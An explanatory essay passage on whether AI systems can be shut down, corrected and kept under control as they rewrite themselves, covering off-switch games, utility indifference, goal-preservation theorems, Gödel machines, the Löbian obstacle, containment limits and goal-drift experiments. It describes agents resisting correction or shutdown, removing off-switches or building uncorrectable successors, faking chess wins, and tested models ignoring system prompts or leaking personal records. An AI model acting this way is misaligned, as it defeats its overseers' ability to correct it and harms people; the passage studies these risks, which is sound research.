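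Thorstad's main objection is to how much Thornley's agent gives up. He compares its reasoning with a bad argument for not paying tax: you will be better off having kept the money whether or not you are jailed, so you shouldn't pay. The argument fails because not paying makes jail more likely. Thornley's agent likewise gives no weight to the fact that pressing a button would give it a longer run in which to do more good. In one of Thorstad's examples, an ordinary agent presses the button and collects both coins, while Thornley's agent does so only about half the time. The loss has no upper limit, since Thornley's agent would make the same random choice if the longer run offered a thousand coins.

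The objection applies most clearly when an agent can decide exactly how long it will run. In many jobs it can't, because its operators might stop it at any moment whatever it does. An agent that does its best for each possible running time then does useful work. Thornley has argued that such agents can be useful in the ordinary sense, but Cullen and colleagues leave testing that claim to future work. They also acknowledge that an agent might make other agents without the same restraint. An exact copy would share the restraint, and an agent that won't give anything up to delay shutdown also won't give anything up to hide what it is doing, but neither point rules out the problem.

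The design is meant as a failsafe for systems that have otherwise learned the wrong goals. That makes sense only if it is easier to train a system to have no preference about shutdown than to train it to have good goals. Thornley expects this to be the case because a trainer can easily observe how long a run lasts but can't easily tell whether an action was good for people. Nobody has yet tested this on a system capable enough to make shutdown difficult.

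### When the goal is the system's own

In all these designs, the builders can choose how much value the system places on being shut down. They would have much less freedom to do this with a machine like Di Paolo's robot, which would put its own existence before its operators' goals. Russell's robot protects itself only so that it can deliver the coffee, and has no reason to afterward, whereas Di Paolo's robot would always have a reason to protect itself, even when it had no task.

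The off-switch game roughly illustrates the difference. Suppose the robot still wants what is best for the person, but shutdown also lowers the robot's own utility by c. If the person never makes mistakes, deferring leads to a good action 60% of the time and to shutdown 40% of the time, so it is worth 6 − 0.4c. Acting at once is still worth 2. When c is more than 10, the robot does better by acting at once, even though it knows the person is always right. More uncertainty about what the person wants might not help, because the robot isn't resisting out of confidence in its own judgement.

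The other designs would also be hard to apply to this robot. To make it indifferent, the designers would have to give it a reward exactly equal to the value it places on its own existence, which they didn't choose and which would change with its condition. Training it to have no preference between long and short runs would work against the concern that, on Di Paolo's account, makes its goals its own. If the training succeeded completely, the robot might no longer care much about anything.

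A being with a stake in its own survival can still accept correction. Thorstad's dog likes to eat disgusting things it finds on walks, but when he asks it to drop them, it prefers to let go and does. Dogs have needs of their own and still learn to accept correction, partly because people can offer them food and company in return. A person who endorses being corrected, as a good apprentice does, has made correction one of their own goals in Frankfurt's sense.

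A system with a supplied goal can be harder to control in other respects than one with goals of its own. Di Paolo's robot would have to rest, and it would depend on energy and repairs that its operators could withhold. A software agent told to maximise profit has no such limits of its own, and if it could copy itself, switching off one machine might not stop it. Control therefore depends less on whether the goal is the system's own than on how much the system would lose by being shut down, what it could do to prevent that, and whether its designers can change either.

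## Whether a system that can rewrite itself keeps its goals

An agent that can write software may also be able to edit its own code or train its replacement. If so, a goal or off-switch its designers built in will last only if the agent has reason to keep it or people can stop the agent from removing it.

### What a system can rewrite

Self-modification covers several kinds of change, and they affect control in different ways.

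- *Tools and code.* The agent rewrites the programs it uses, or the harness that runs it. People can read the new code and restore the old version, but until they do, the new harness may skip a safety check.
- *Learned parameters.* The agent trains its model further, perhaps on its own output. Nobody can tell what the model will do by reading the changed numbers, so people have to test it again. According to *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026), a survey, self-training can make a model less likely to refuse unsafe requests.
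- *The goal.* The agent changes what it counts as success. This also affects every later change, because the agent will judge those by the new goal.
- *A successor.* The agent builds or trains another system. The original may still obey its operators while the new one does not.

*Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) adds that an agent can also change the procedure it uses to change itself. People who approved that procedure have therefore not approved the versions that may replace it.

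Learning does not always count as self-modification in this sense. A program that follows one fixed learning rule may behave differently every day without ever rewriting the rule. Self-modification can also be accidental, as when a Mars rover drives into a rock and damages its computer.

### Three ways to judge a changed future

Suppose an AI research assistant has the goal of finishing papers. It scores 1 point for each paper and expects to finish ten. It discovers that it can replace this goal with one that gives a score of 100 points whatever happens. After the switch, it would have no reason to write anything, so it would finish no papers.

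Whether a system that can rewrite itself keeps its goal depends on how it evaluates a future in which that goal is different. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) compares three kinds of agent. A hedonistic agent scores the future by whatever goal it will have at the time. An ignorant agent scores it by its present goal, but expects to go on acting as it does now. A realistic agent also uses its present goal, but predicts that it will act on the new goal after the change.

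| Agent | Value of keeping the goal | Value of switching | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 10 | 100 | Switches |
| Ignorant | 10 | 10 | Sees no difference, so may do either |
| Realistic | 10 | 0 | Keeps the goal |

In simplified notation, the realistic agent values an action at

E[u(now) + γ × V(now, next policy)]

Here u(now) is the utility of the next step, measured by the agent's present goal. V is the value, by that same goal, of everything the agent will do afterwards under its next policy, which is the policy it has after the modification. The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. The ignorant agent uses its present policy instead of its next one, and the hedonistic agent uses its future goal instead of its present one. In the model, the utility of each step lies between 0 and 1, so the two scores in the example would become 0.1 and 1, which doesn't affect the choice.

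Everitt and colleagues describe an agent that plays chess by typing its moves into a text interface. A bug in the interface lets it type a command that sets its utility to 1 forever. A hedonistic agent would do this, and would then only have to stop anyone from changing its utility back. At worst, it might care only about surviving to enjoy its score, but it might equally not care whether anyone shut it down. A realistic agent would not use the command, because a future self with a guaranteed score would play worse chess.

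The realistic agent might still cheat by altering the chess program to report wins that never happened. Its goal would stay the same, but it would judge its success by false information. An agent that keeps its goal may therefore still not do what its designers intended.

### What the theorem assumes

Everitt and colleagues prove that a realistic agent that starts with the best policy for its goal will only rewrite itself in ways that are harmless to that goal. Every later version will go on choosing actions that are best by the original goal. It may still make useful changes, such as speeding up its calculations. The proof rests on several assumptions:

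- The agent chooses perfectly, and knows which of its actions will change it and how.
- Its goal scores what happens in the world and attaches no value to the modifications themselves.
- What the agent observes depends on what it does in the world, but not on how it has modified itself.
- Only the agent changes its goal. Nobody else does so.

The result also covers only situations that the agent reaches. A later version might have bad plans for situations that its choices will never lead to.

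The assumption of perfect choice matters most for real systems. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak, 2020) shows that the result does not carry over to agents with limited rationality. One concern is that small risks add up. If each rewrite had a 99% chance of leaving the goal intact, the goal would have only about a 37% chance of surviving 100 rewrites.

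### When changing a goal serves it

Bostrom expects most agents to protect their final goals, but he also listed exceptions. An agent may serve its present goal better by changing that goal to win another agent's trust. Suppose the research assistant could finish 14 papers with another laboratory's data, but the laboratory will share the data only if it can verify that the assistant values keeping promises. The assistant would finish one fewer paper because it kept its promises, but that would still leave it with 13 papers instead of 10, so even a realistic agent would adopt the new value.

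An agent might also delete part of its goal to save resources. Suppose that part covers a situation that has one chance in 10,000 of arising, and ignoring it then would lose the agent the equivalent of five papers. The expected loss from deleting it is 0.0005 papers. If storing and consulting it uses computing time worth 0.01 papers, the agent has reason to delete it.

Some goals also refer to their own revision. A person may want to become more compassionate, and a designer could give a machine the goal of adopting whatever corrections its operators make. For such an agent, accepting a new goal is part of achieving the old one.

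Each of these cases breaks one of the theorem's conditions, so none of them contradicts it. The laboratory responds to the modification itself, so what the assistant observes depends on how it has changed. The theorem also assumes that storage and calculation use no resources, and it excludes goals that assign value to particular modifications. An agent that cooperates with others and has limited computing power may therefore have more reason to change its goals than the theorem implies.

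### Animals do not guard their wants

A hungry dog eats even though eating will remove its desire for meat. Eating is supposed to end hunger, even if it might seem to destroy the dog's goal when judged by what the dog wants now. Experience also changes wants. *Artificial Id* (Shkolnikov, 2026) gives the example of the slime mould, a brainless organism that gradually stops responding to a harmless irritant and responds again after a period without it.

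In Keramati and Gutkin's homeostatic model, the value of food changes from hour to hour, but the rule that relates value to the body's needs stays the same. One could therefore describe a dog as having a fixed utility function that takes its bodily state as an input. This description works for hunger and thirst, but it is less convincing for a person who becomes a parent and comes to care about things that none of their earlier rules seemed to cover.

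People resemble all three of the agents in the theory at different times. Someone who refuses to try heroin because they foresee what they would want afterwards is reasoning like the realistic agent. Someone who lowers their ambitions in order to feel successful is closer to the hedonistic agent, and someone who takes a job without expecting it to change what they value is closer to the ignorant one. So people can be intelligent without consistently guarding their goals. This is only a weak reason to doubt that every intelligent machine would guard its goals, because a machine may be able to edit them directly, and people can't.

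### A mistaken goal gets the same protection

The realistic agent is the safest of the three if its goal is right. If the goal is wrong, the same reasoning makes it resist correction, as Everitt and colleagues point out. Suppose the designers of the research assistant wanted good papers but gave it the goal of finishing as many papers as possible, regardless of quality. If they corrected the goal, the assistant would finish four careful papers instead of ten careless ones. That is six fewer papers, which is worse by its present goal, so the assistant has reason to prevent the correction. It would have the same reason to stop a thief from reprogramming it, since its calculation doesn't distinguish between a thief and its designers.

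A realistic agent may also resist learning. If its designers expect its goal to improve as it finds out what people value, but it judges its options by the first version of that goal, it has reason to turn itself into an agent that doesn't learn. It may also remove its habit of trying unfamiliar actions, because exploration usually lowers the results it expects.

An agent would be easier to correct if it didn't foresee that a new goal would change what it does. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) describes designs that use this by making an agent act as if it would never be shut down or modified. But an agent that ignores the effects of modification may also damage itself by accident. Designers would have to keep it from anticipating the effects of their corrections while leaving it careful about everything else.

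### Passing the off-switch on

An agent could obey its own off-switch and still build a successor without one. This is a particular weakness of utility indifference, which gives the agent enough compensation to make shutdown no worse than continuing. Suppose the indifferent delivery robot can build a helper, and giving the helper a working off-switch takes work worth 0.1. The switch delivers no parcels and doesn't affect the robot's own compensation, so the robot leaves it out, even though it has no wish to escape control.

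How the compensation is calculated also matters. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) examines a naive version in which an agent that shuts down receives the reward it would otherwise expect from the point where somebody can press the button. Suppose a robot expects a reward of 8 from an uninterrupted round, but only 5 once somebody has stopped it at the switch, because it has lost time. Shutdown then also gives it 5, so at the switch the robot is indifferent. But if modifying itself to have no switch reduces its reward by only 1, it would end up with 7, so it has reason to remove the switch before anyone reaches for it. The suggested fix is to base the compensation on the reward the robot would get by avoiding shutdown altogether.

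Under another design, called causal indifference, the agent gains nothing by influencing whether a shutdown instruction arrives, but it does better if it can follow one that does. According to *Human Control*, this gives the agent a reason not to build subagents that nobody can correct, because they would leave it unable to carry out the instruction. The design doesn't give it a reason to keep the human properly informed, so the human may not know when to send the instruction.

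*Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) uses goal preservation to maintain an agent's shutdown behaviour. The agent's reward function includes this behaviour, so when the agent protects its reward function it also protects the behaviour, and any successor must have it. The proof requires that the reward for the main task contain no incentive of its own to manipulate the shutdown button, that the world allow the agent to avoid a penalty built into the design, and that engineers add some physical safeguards.

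An agent that resists changes to its goals would also pass its shutdown rule on to its successors. This is a safeguard only if the designers got the rule right, because the agent would pass on any gap in it too. To build corrigible successors, an agent must accept its own shutdown, value the operators' ability to correct whatever it builds, and predict correctly whether a successor will preserve that ability.

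### Drift without a decision

Today's language-model agents usually get their goals from a system prompt, the standing instructions a model reads before anything else. Over a long task, their behaviour may move away from these instructions, which researchers call goal drift. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, tested this by putting models in charge of a simulated investment fund, with the goal of either maximising profit or minimising carbon emissions. The models received news and stakeholder emails that pushed them towards the other goal, but no instruction to change goals.

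The drift score compares a model's investments under such pressure with its investments in a run without it. If the model puts 80% of its budget into suitable stocks without pressure and 60% with it, the score is 0.2. Arike and colleagues tested four models from 2024, with 20 runs in each condition. When the prompt only stated the goal, final scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 for the profit goal and from 0.25 to 0.37 for the emissions goal. Telling the models to pursue only that goal reduced drift significantly in every case.

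In a harder version, the models were told to make money first, so that they could reduce emissions later, and then to switch to that goal. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 steps of making money. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never put new money into the wrong stocks in 240 runs, though in the hardest conditions it sometimes failed to sell the ones it already held. The other models also tended to fail more by keeping old investments than by making bad new ones.

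To find the cause, Arike and colleagues replaced the money-making phase with a single repeated token of the same length. Drift mostly fell, so distance from the instructions explains little of it. They then restored the incoming messages but replaced the model's own replies with meaningless sentences, and drift increased with the number of such replies. This suggests the models were copying the pattern of their earlier behaviour, though most of the correlations behind this explanation were not statistically significant.

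Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the trading test with newer models, using ten runs for each experiment.

| Test | What happened |
|---|---|
| 30 steps of pressure against the profit goal | GPT-4o-mini drifted, but the newer models showed almost no drift |
| A newer model takes over after GPT-4o-mini has drifted for 30 steps | Qwen3-235B and the standard Gemini 2.5 Flash generally drifted further, and only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently kept to the goal |
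| A newer model takes over 10 steps after GPT-4o-mini should have switched goals, following a 32-step temporary phase | Only GPT-5.1 consistently recovered completely within 10 steps |
| Experimenters reverse the goal in the system prompt after 15 steps | Qwen3-235B and the standard Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept to the old goal, while the reasoning version of Sonnet adapted well |

The last result matters for control because the models kept pursuing a goal that the experimenters had already replaced. This looks like goal preservation, but Menon and colleagues could not tell whether the models had failed to notice the change or had ignored it deliberately. A correction can therefore fail even if the agent is not trying to resist it. In a second setting, sorting patients in an emergency room, most models recovered much better from GPT-4o-mini's mistakes. The tests offered only two clear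 goals, and these models are no longer the newest, so the results are better evidence of how drift works than of how common it is now.

Goal drift also has causes other than copying. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) gave three coding models 12 programming requests in a row, with ten runs per condition. In one experiment, the system prompt required the model to favour speed by skipping a repeated security check, while comments in the code gave reasons to favour security. The share of runs in which GPT-5 mini violated the prompt rose to 100% by the ninth request. The model showed little drift when the prompt favoured security and the comments favoured speed.

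Here the model seems to have moved towards something its training had taught it to value. Even so, anyone who can edit the code could invent a security worry to turn the agent against legitimate instructions. Such shifts can also make an agent less safe. Grok Code Fast 1 sometimes exported personal records without anonymising them when comments argued that this made the data more useful.

*The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes* (2026) distinguishes two further failures. The goal may disappear from the text the model is working with, or it may still be there but the model can no longer identify which object it refers to. Repeating the goal would help in the first case but not necessarily in the second.

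### How drift differs from choosing a new goal

An agent that chooses to modify its goal foresees the change and compares the results of making it with the results of not making it. The models in the drift experiments made no such comparison, and their parameters stayed the same. Their behaviour changed because of what had accumulated in the conversation, and starting again with the original instructions would undo the change. The theorem about realistic agents doesn't cover this kind of drift, because it applies to agents deciding whether to modify their goals.

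Drift is also hard to detect. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes it as emerging gradually from actions that each look plausible. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) says that evaluators have no agreed way to tell drift from sensible adaptation. For example, an agent that changes its priorities after new intelligence arrives may be doing what its commander wants.

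The two can combine when an agent keeps what it has learned. If it saves a bad habit in its memory or trains on its own transcripts, a fresh start will no longer remove the habit. *SEABench* (2026), a test of self-changing agents, focuses on harm that arises this way without an attacker, such as when an agent applies a user's feedback too broadly. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) suggests that safety training may be so shallow that later changes can erode it, and that agents may trust their own past experience too much. These explanations are hypotheses, but they describe how a goal could change permanently without the agent deciding to change it.

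### Models that edit their own instructions

In *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, Stroganov (2026) gave six language models tools to rewrite their own system prompts. Each model started with an empty prompt, drafted a new one, tried it out in conversations, and then either adopted it or declared that it had finished. In some runs the model was given no goal, in some it was asked to make itself happier, and in some it was asked to make itself better in whatever sense it chose. Each model did three runs of each kind, for a total of 54.

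The two Claude models declared that they were finished in every run. GPT-4o did so in only 11% of its runs, and Stroganov extended one of its other runs to 101 rounds. Honesty, clarity and curiosity appeared in the prompts of all six models and stayed through repeated rewriting, although the wording changed.

This is weak evidence of goal preservation. Stroganov measured the content of the prompts, and a model can write that it values honesty without behaving honestly. The models also could not change their learned parameters, so the same trained habits may have produced similar prompts each time. Because the prompts started empty, the models had no assigned goal to keep or abandon.

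In *Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build*, Liang, Waldner and Miikkulainen (2026) assigned values to agents running on Claude Opus 5. The agents improved programs for six tasks over 15 sessions, with ten runs per task for each set of values. The framework restored the original values and safety rules at the start of each session, so the agents could improve their code and tools but not change these instructions. Agents told to value openness to change did better than agents told to value caution and tradition. Pooled across the tasks, the difference is roughly equivalent to a run from the first group beating a run from the second 79% of the time.

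When Liang and colleagues let the agents revise their values, the differences in performance narrowed. Agents that started with the best-performing values did worse, and those that started with the worst-performing ones did better, so the agents did not reliably preserve the advantages of their starting values. But these values were advice on how to improve a score, closer to an intermediate goal than a final one. An agent that protects its final goal can still revise its methods, and may make them worse.

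### A drive that lasts from task to task

Most agents stop when their task ends. In his 2026 proposal, Shkolnikov would give an agent a persistent internal drive, which he calls an artificial id, after Freud's name for the instinctive part of the mind. The drive would determine whether the agent should continue, stop or switch to something else, and a language model, acting as the ego, would work out how to do it. The drive would adapt to what happened and carry its state from one task to the next.

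Shkolnikov proposes surrounding this system with an alignment boundary, a set of controls that the drive cannot change. These controls would determine which observations the system trusts, which consequences may shape the drive, what it remembers, and what authority it has. The drive could not increase its own permissions, issue itself credentials, or erase the record of its actions.

Shkolnikov tested only whether a useful drive could arise in a very simple controller. Each controller steered a simulated body around a dish that contained food. It had a limited lifetime, which ran down 20 times more slowly near food. When it expired, a mutated copy of a surviving controller took over its body. No controller received a reward or an instruction to approach food. In the experiments that required sensing, the controller had 20 adjustable numbers, far too few for general reasoning. Shkolnikov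 ran 2,048 lineages of controllers in each condition and repeated each condition three times.

| Conditions in the dish | Result |
|---|---|
| A rough guidance signal brings the body close to the food | Selection found a constant backward push that kept the body near the food without using the sensors |
| The guidance is out of date | Controllers learned to use the food sensor, and spent 68%, 74% and 86% of their time near food, against 40.5% for the best constant push |
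| The food sensor's left and right are reversed | Populations that could no longer change fell below 1%, while those that could change recovered to above 40.5% in all three runs |
| The other source becomes the food | Adaptive populations reached 80%, 54% and 72%, against 43%, 17% and 20% for unchanging ones |

The experiment shows that selection can produce adaptive behaviour without giving the controller a goal to represent. But Shkolnikov set the standard of success by making controllers last longer near food, and he grants that this amounts to a fitness criterion for the population. The controllers are therefore like animals shaped by natural selection, not individuals that choose to rewrite their goals, because the changes happen when one controller replaces another.

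The backward push is the most useful warning, because Shkolnikov had expected the controllers to steer with their sensors, but selection kept whatever helped them last longer. If something similar happened in a capable agent, a drive that had been compatible with a safety rule might lead the agent to break the rule once that helped it continue. This is close to the blind selection that Boudry and Friederich consider dangerous, although Shkolnikov's design does not require mutation or competing copies after deployment.

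He did not test a drive joined to a language model, whether the drive would persist across tasks, or the alignment boundary. The proposed artificial id would also need different controls from a realistic agent, which would keep its goal however much the world changed. The id is useful because it changes what it pursues, so its operators could not rely on it to preserve their intentions. The boundary would therefore have to restrain every version of the drive, including any copies that kept running after the operators had switched off the original.

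## Whether a rewritten system can be checked and kept under control

A safeguard that has to hold for every later version of a system must work on versions that don't exist yet. Before each rewrite takes effect, a person or a program has to decide whether to accept it, and can base that decision on a proof or a test. A proof can cover situations that nobody has tried, provided its assumptions hold. A test needs fewer assumptions but covers only the tasks in it.

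### A machine that waits for a proof

Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, designed a program that may rewrite any part of itself, but only after it has proved that the rewrite is useful. He named it after the logician Kurt Gödel, who showed in 1931 how a mathematical formula can refer to itself. The machine starts with a problem solver, which deals with the outside world and may be quite poor, and a proof searcher, which looks for improvements. The searcher works from axioms, statements that it takes as true without proof. These describe the hardware, the initial software, whatever the designers know about the environment, the cost of each operation, and the utility function. The machine then works as follows:

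1. The problem solver carries on with its task while the searcher generates candidate programs and tries to prove something about each.
2. The searcher succeeds when it proves a "target theorem". This is the statement that, by the present utility function, switching to the candidate at a certain moment brings higher expected utility than continuing with the present software.
3. The machine checks that the moment has not already passed, and then hands control to the candidate.
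4. The candidate may rewrite all the software, including the proof searcher. If a searcher remains, it goes on looking for further improvements.

In the second step, a candidate has to beat more than the present software's current performance, because keeping that software includes continuing to search. Suppose a machine has 1,000 hours left and solves one equation an hour while it searches. It finds a candidate that solves two an hour but would delete the searcher. Switching now yields 2,000 equations, and never switching yields 1,000. But if another 100 hours of searching would find a program that solves three an hour, waiting yields 100 + 900 × 3 = 2,800. The target theorem is then false for the first candidate, so a machine with sound axioms can't prove it.

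Schmidhuber's main theorem is that if the machine's axioms don't lead to a contradiction, any rewrite it makes is better by its utility function than waiting for a different one. The proof that justifies a rewrite must also account for everything the new software will do, including its own later rewrites, so the machine doesn't need a second proof system to supervise the first.

The theorem doesn't guarantee that the machine will ever improve. Gödel showed that any consistent formal system strong enough for arithmetic cannot prove some true statements. If one of those statements is that a change would be useful, the machine has to ignore the change. It also has to ignore improvements whose proofs are too long for its time and memory. Some proofs should be easy, such as showing that doubling the speed of a subroutine is worth a brief interruption, because the machine only has to prove which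 option is better, without calculating their exact utilities.

### What the designers still have to get right

In his short summary in *2006* (2007), Schmidhuber describes a Gödel machine's goal as "an arbitrary user-defined utility function", so the user supplies the goal. The machine may change its utility function, but only if it can prove that the new one is better by the standard of the old one. Like the realistic agent, it would therefore protect a mistaken goal as firmly as a good one.

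Some of Schmidhuber's examples show how much the proof requirement allows. A machine with 100 years to live might spend the first ten using the physical resources around it to build faster hardware, if it could prove that this would increase its total reward. In an environment that rewards endless repetition of one simple action, it might delete most of its software, including the proof searcher. Both changes meet the requirement, which takes the operators and their off-switch into account only if the designers put them into the axioms or the utility function.

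The axioms can also be wrong. A rewrite proved useful on an ideal chip may not be useful on a real one, and Schmidhuber acknowledges that all physical hardware makes errors. He suggests a version of the machine whose theorems hold only with a certain probability. People are much harder to describe than hardware. To prove that a new version will treat its operators well, the machine would need axioms about how people behave and what counts as treating them well, and nobody knows how to write these.

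### Why a system can't vouch for its equal

Suppose a program, the parent, is considering whether to build a successor that is better at finding plans. The parent can't approve each plan in advance, because if it could foresee them all, it wouldn't need a successor. But it can read the successor's code and confirm that the successor acts only after proving that an action is safe. To approve the successor, the parent must also be able to infer that an action is safe from the fact that the successor has proved it safe. A theorem that the mathematician Martin Löb published in 1955 blocks this inference when both programs use the same axioms, even though the step looks trivial.

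Call the axioms and rules of proof T, and let φ be any statement. According to Löb's theorem, T can prove "if T proves φ, then φ is true" only if T can prove φ itself. The argument uses a sentence that refers to itself:

1. Assume that T can prove "if T proves φ, then φ is true".
2. Let L be the sentence "if T proves L, then φ is true". Gödel's method makes it possible to write such a sentence in arithmetic.
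3. Suppose T proves L. Then T can also prove that it proves L, since checking a proof is a mechanical task. Combining L with this fact gives φ. So if T proves L, it also proves φ, and T is strong enough to prove this.
4. By the assumption in step 1, once T proves φ, φ is true. T can therefore prove "if T proves L, then φ is true".
5. That sentence is L, so T has proved L.
6. T can confirm that it has proved L, and φ then follows from step 4.

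Now let φ be "this rewrite is safe". If T could prove, for every rewrite, that the rewrite is safe if T proves it safe, then the six steps would give a proof that every rewrite is safe, including one that shuts off a hospital's power. If T could prove the same kind of guarantee for the statement 0 = 1, the steps would give a proof that 0 = 1. A consistent system therefore can't prove, in general, that whatever it proves is true.

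Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff applied this to self-modifying systems in 2013 and called the resulting problem the Löbian obstacle. As *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) explains their result, a parent program can prove that its successor's axioms are consistent only if the successor's theory is weaker than its own, meaning that it proves fewer statements. Each generation would therefore be weaker than the last. For example, the designers could start with ordinary arithmetic and add ten axioms, each guaranteeing that everything before it is consistent. Each parent could then approve a successor with one fewer axiom, but after ten generations none of the added axioms would be left.

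*Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) finds the same difficulty outside arithmetic, in several standard logics of knowledge and belief, which underlie most models of agents in game theory, computer science and philosophy. These logics become inconsistent once an agent can form sentences like L about its own beliefs. The paper offers two new logics that avoid the problem. Any such logic must give up at least one of the assumptions behind Löb's theorem, such as the assumption that if the agent can prove something, it can also prove that it can prove it.

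One way to partly avoid the obstacle is to let the successor reason but not act. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) proposes reducing the successor to an assistant that proves theorems. The original program then has to accept individual results as they arrive, which is easier than guaranteeing in advance everything the successor might conclude. In a machine that rewrites itself, this could mean preventing it from changing some of its code. The drawback is that the part of the system that acts never improves, however capable the assistant becomes. Operators might gladly accept this, since they would want the code that responds to the off-switch to stay fixed anyway.

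A successor that surpasses its parent is the case that matters most. *New report* (2015), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, introduces a paper by Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares on how an agent can reason reliably about future versions of itself when they may far surpass human intelligence. But Löb's theorem limits only what a system can prove in general about systems equal to it, so the parent can still check any single proof the successor gives it. People can also examine the successor using stronger axioms than its own, though they have to take those axioms on trust, much as mathematicians do with arithmetic. The obstacle is therefore more serious for a long line of machines that approve one another than for people who check each machine from outside.

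### Can any procedure recognise every harmful program?

People who check a system from outside face a different limit. In *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016, published in a journal in 2021), Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues argue that no procedure can decide for every program whether it will harm people. Their argument relies on the halting problem, which is to decide whether a given program will eventually stop or run forever. Alan Turing and Alonzo Church showed in 1936 that no general method can solve it.

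Suppose somebody had a perfect harm checker. They could take any program, remove its access to the outside world, and add a harmful instruction at the end. The combined program would do harm if the original part stops, and otherwise it would never reach the harmful instruction. Running the checker on it would therefore show whether the original program stops. No method can determine that for every program, so a perfect harm checker can't exist.

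A short program could search the even numbers from 4 upwards for one that is not the sum of two primes, and open a dam if it found one. Christian Goldbach conjectured in 1742 that there is no such number, and nobody has proved it. A perfect harm checker would have to settle Goldbach's conjecture to determine whether the dam was safe.

Alfonseca and colleagues apply this to superintelligence, meaning an AI system far more intelligent than the best human minds, by assuming that such a system could simulate any program on any input. They conclude that nobody can compute a strategy that stops the system whenever it would do harm and lets it run otherwise. This conclusion depends on the requirement to let the system run when it would do no harm. No theorem rules out a cautious checker that answers "proved harmless", "proved harmful" or "don't know" and blocks everything except the first. It would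 block the program with the dam, along with many programs that are harmless but hard to prove so.

Engineers can reduce that drawback by building programs that can be checked. For example, a program whose loops each run a fixed number of times is certain to stop. Alfonseca and colleagues mention the use of formal verification, which proves mathematically that software meets its specification, in train scheduling. But they argue that it works only for highly restricted programs and inputs. To help with problems like epidemics and poverty, they say, a superintelligent system would need to be written in a general-purpose programming language and take the state of the world as its input.

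This reply overstates the importance of the programming language. Engineers have proved properties of particular programs written in general-purpose languages, which is possible because the theorem rules out only a single method that works for all programs. The paper's own example is a contest to find the very small program that writes the most symbols before it stops. The problem has no general solution, but one case has since been solved. For programs with five internal states, the best known candidate ran for 47,176,870 steps, and about 40 others had resisted analysis. In 2024 a group of mainly amateur researchers proved that the candidate was the winner and had a computer verify the proof.

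Their point about the state of the world is stronger. An engineer can prove from a drug pump's code that it will never deliver more than 5 milligrams an hour, whatever dose an AI system requests, even if nobody understands how the system chooses the dose. But 4 milligrams might kill a particular patient, so proving that the pump will never harm the patient would also require an accurate model of the patient. This obstacle is ignorance about the world, and it would remain even if the halting problem could be solved.

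Schmidhuber makes a related reply to Rice's theorem, which extends the halting result to almost any interesting property of what programs do. He notes that the theorem concerns infinitely many possible inputs, while a real machine meets only a limited number of events in its lifetime. Alfonseca and colleagues observe that people use smartphones every day without any proof that an app won't start a nuclear war. They doubt that this confidence would carry over to a superintelligent system, which is reasonable but doesn't follow from their theorem.

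If a system rewrites itself, a proof about its current code also stops applying after the next rewrite. People have to either repeat the proof for each new version or prevent the system from changing the part the proof covers, as with the fixed pump controller.

### Replacing the proof with a test

Nobody has built a Gödel machine that improves itself much in practice. In *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025), Zhang, Hu and colleagues explain that for most changes to an AI system, it is practically impossible to prove beforehand that they will help. An extra tool might help a programming agent, for example, or it might confuse the language model that has to use it. Their system therefore makes the change and then measures the result.

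It begins with one programming agent, which consists of a language model and a small amount of code that lets the model run commands and edit files. The model itself stays fixed throughout. The code around it changes in a loop:

1. The system picks a parent from an archive of agents. Agents with high scores and few offspring have the best chance, but every agent in the archive has some chance.
2. A model reads the records of the parent's attempts at test problems and proposes a feature to add.
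3. The parent adds the feature to a copy of its own code, which becomes a new agent.
4. The new agent attempts a set of programming problems. If it runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive with its score. Otherwise the system discards it.

Zhang and colleagues ran the loop 80 times on SWE-bench, a collection of faults in real software, and 80 times on Polyglot, a collection of exercises in several programming languages. They also swapped other models into the best agent from the SWE-bench run to see whether its improvements depended on the original model.

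| Problems | Model in the agent during testing | First agent | Best agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| SWE-bench | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| SWE-bench | o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| Polyglot, 50 problems | o3-mini | 14.0% | 38.0% |
| Polyglot, all problems | o3-mini | 14.2% | 30.7% |

The changes were ones a human programmer might make. The first agent could only view and overwrite whole files, while its descendants could view a few lines and replace a single passage. They also made several attempts at a problem and had a model choose the best. The best agent on SWE-bench descended from versions that had scored worse than their parents. The system could build on those versions because it kept them in the archive, whereas a Gödel machine would have needed a proof before adopting them.

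When Zhang and colleagues had the first agent make every change, instead of letting improved agents make the later ones, progress soon slowed. This is direct evidence that the system got better at improving itself, although in a narrow field. The best agent developed on SWE-bench also reached 28.9% on Polyglot, about twice the first agent's score, so its improvements weren't limited to one set of problems.

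The two Polyglot rows show a weakness of selecting agents by test score. The best agent scored 38.0% on the 50 problems that decided its place in the archive, but only 30.7% on the full collection. Luck alone typically shifts a score on 50 problems by about 7 percentage points, and the highest of many scores tends to belong to an agent that was lucky. More problems would reduce this error, but no practical number would reliably catch rare failures. If a rewrite made an agent do something dangerous once in 1,000 tasks, a test of 200 tasks would miss it about 82% of the time.

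### Keeping the score while missing the point

Zhang and colleagues ran the agents in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what a program can reach, and gave each run a strict time limit. The agents could rewrite their own Python code, but they couldn't change the rules for choosing parents or keeping the archive. The archive recorded which agent had produced which, so the people monitoring the changes could trace a fault and go back to an earlier version. But nobody had to approve a change before the system tested it and added it to the archive. Zhang and colleagues found no evidence of harmful or malicious behaviour in the agents.

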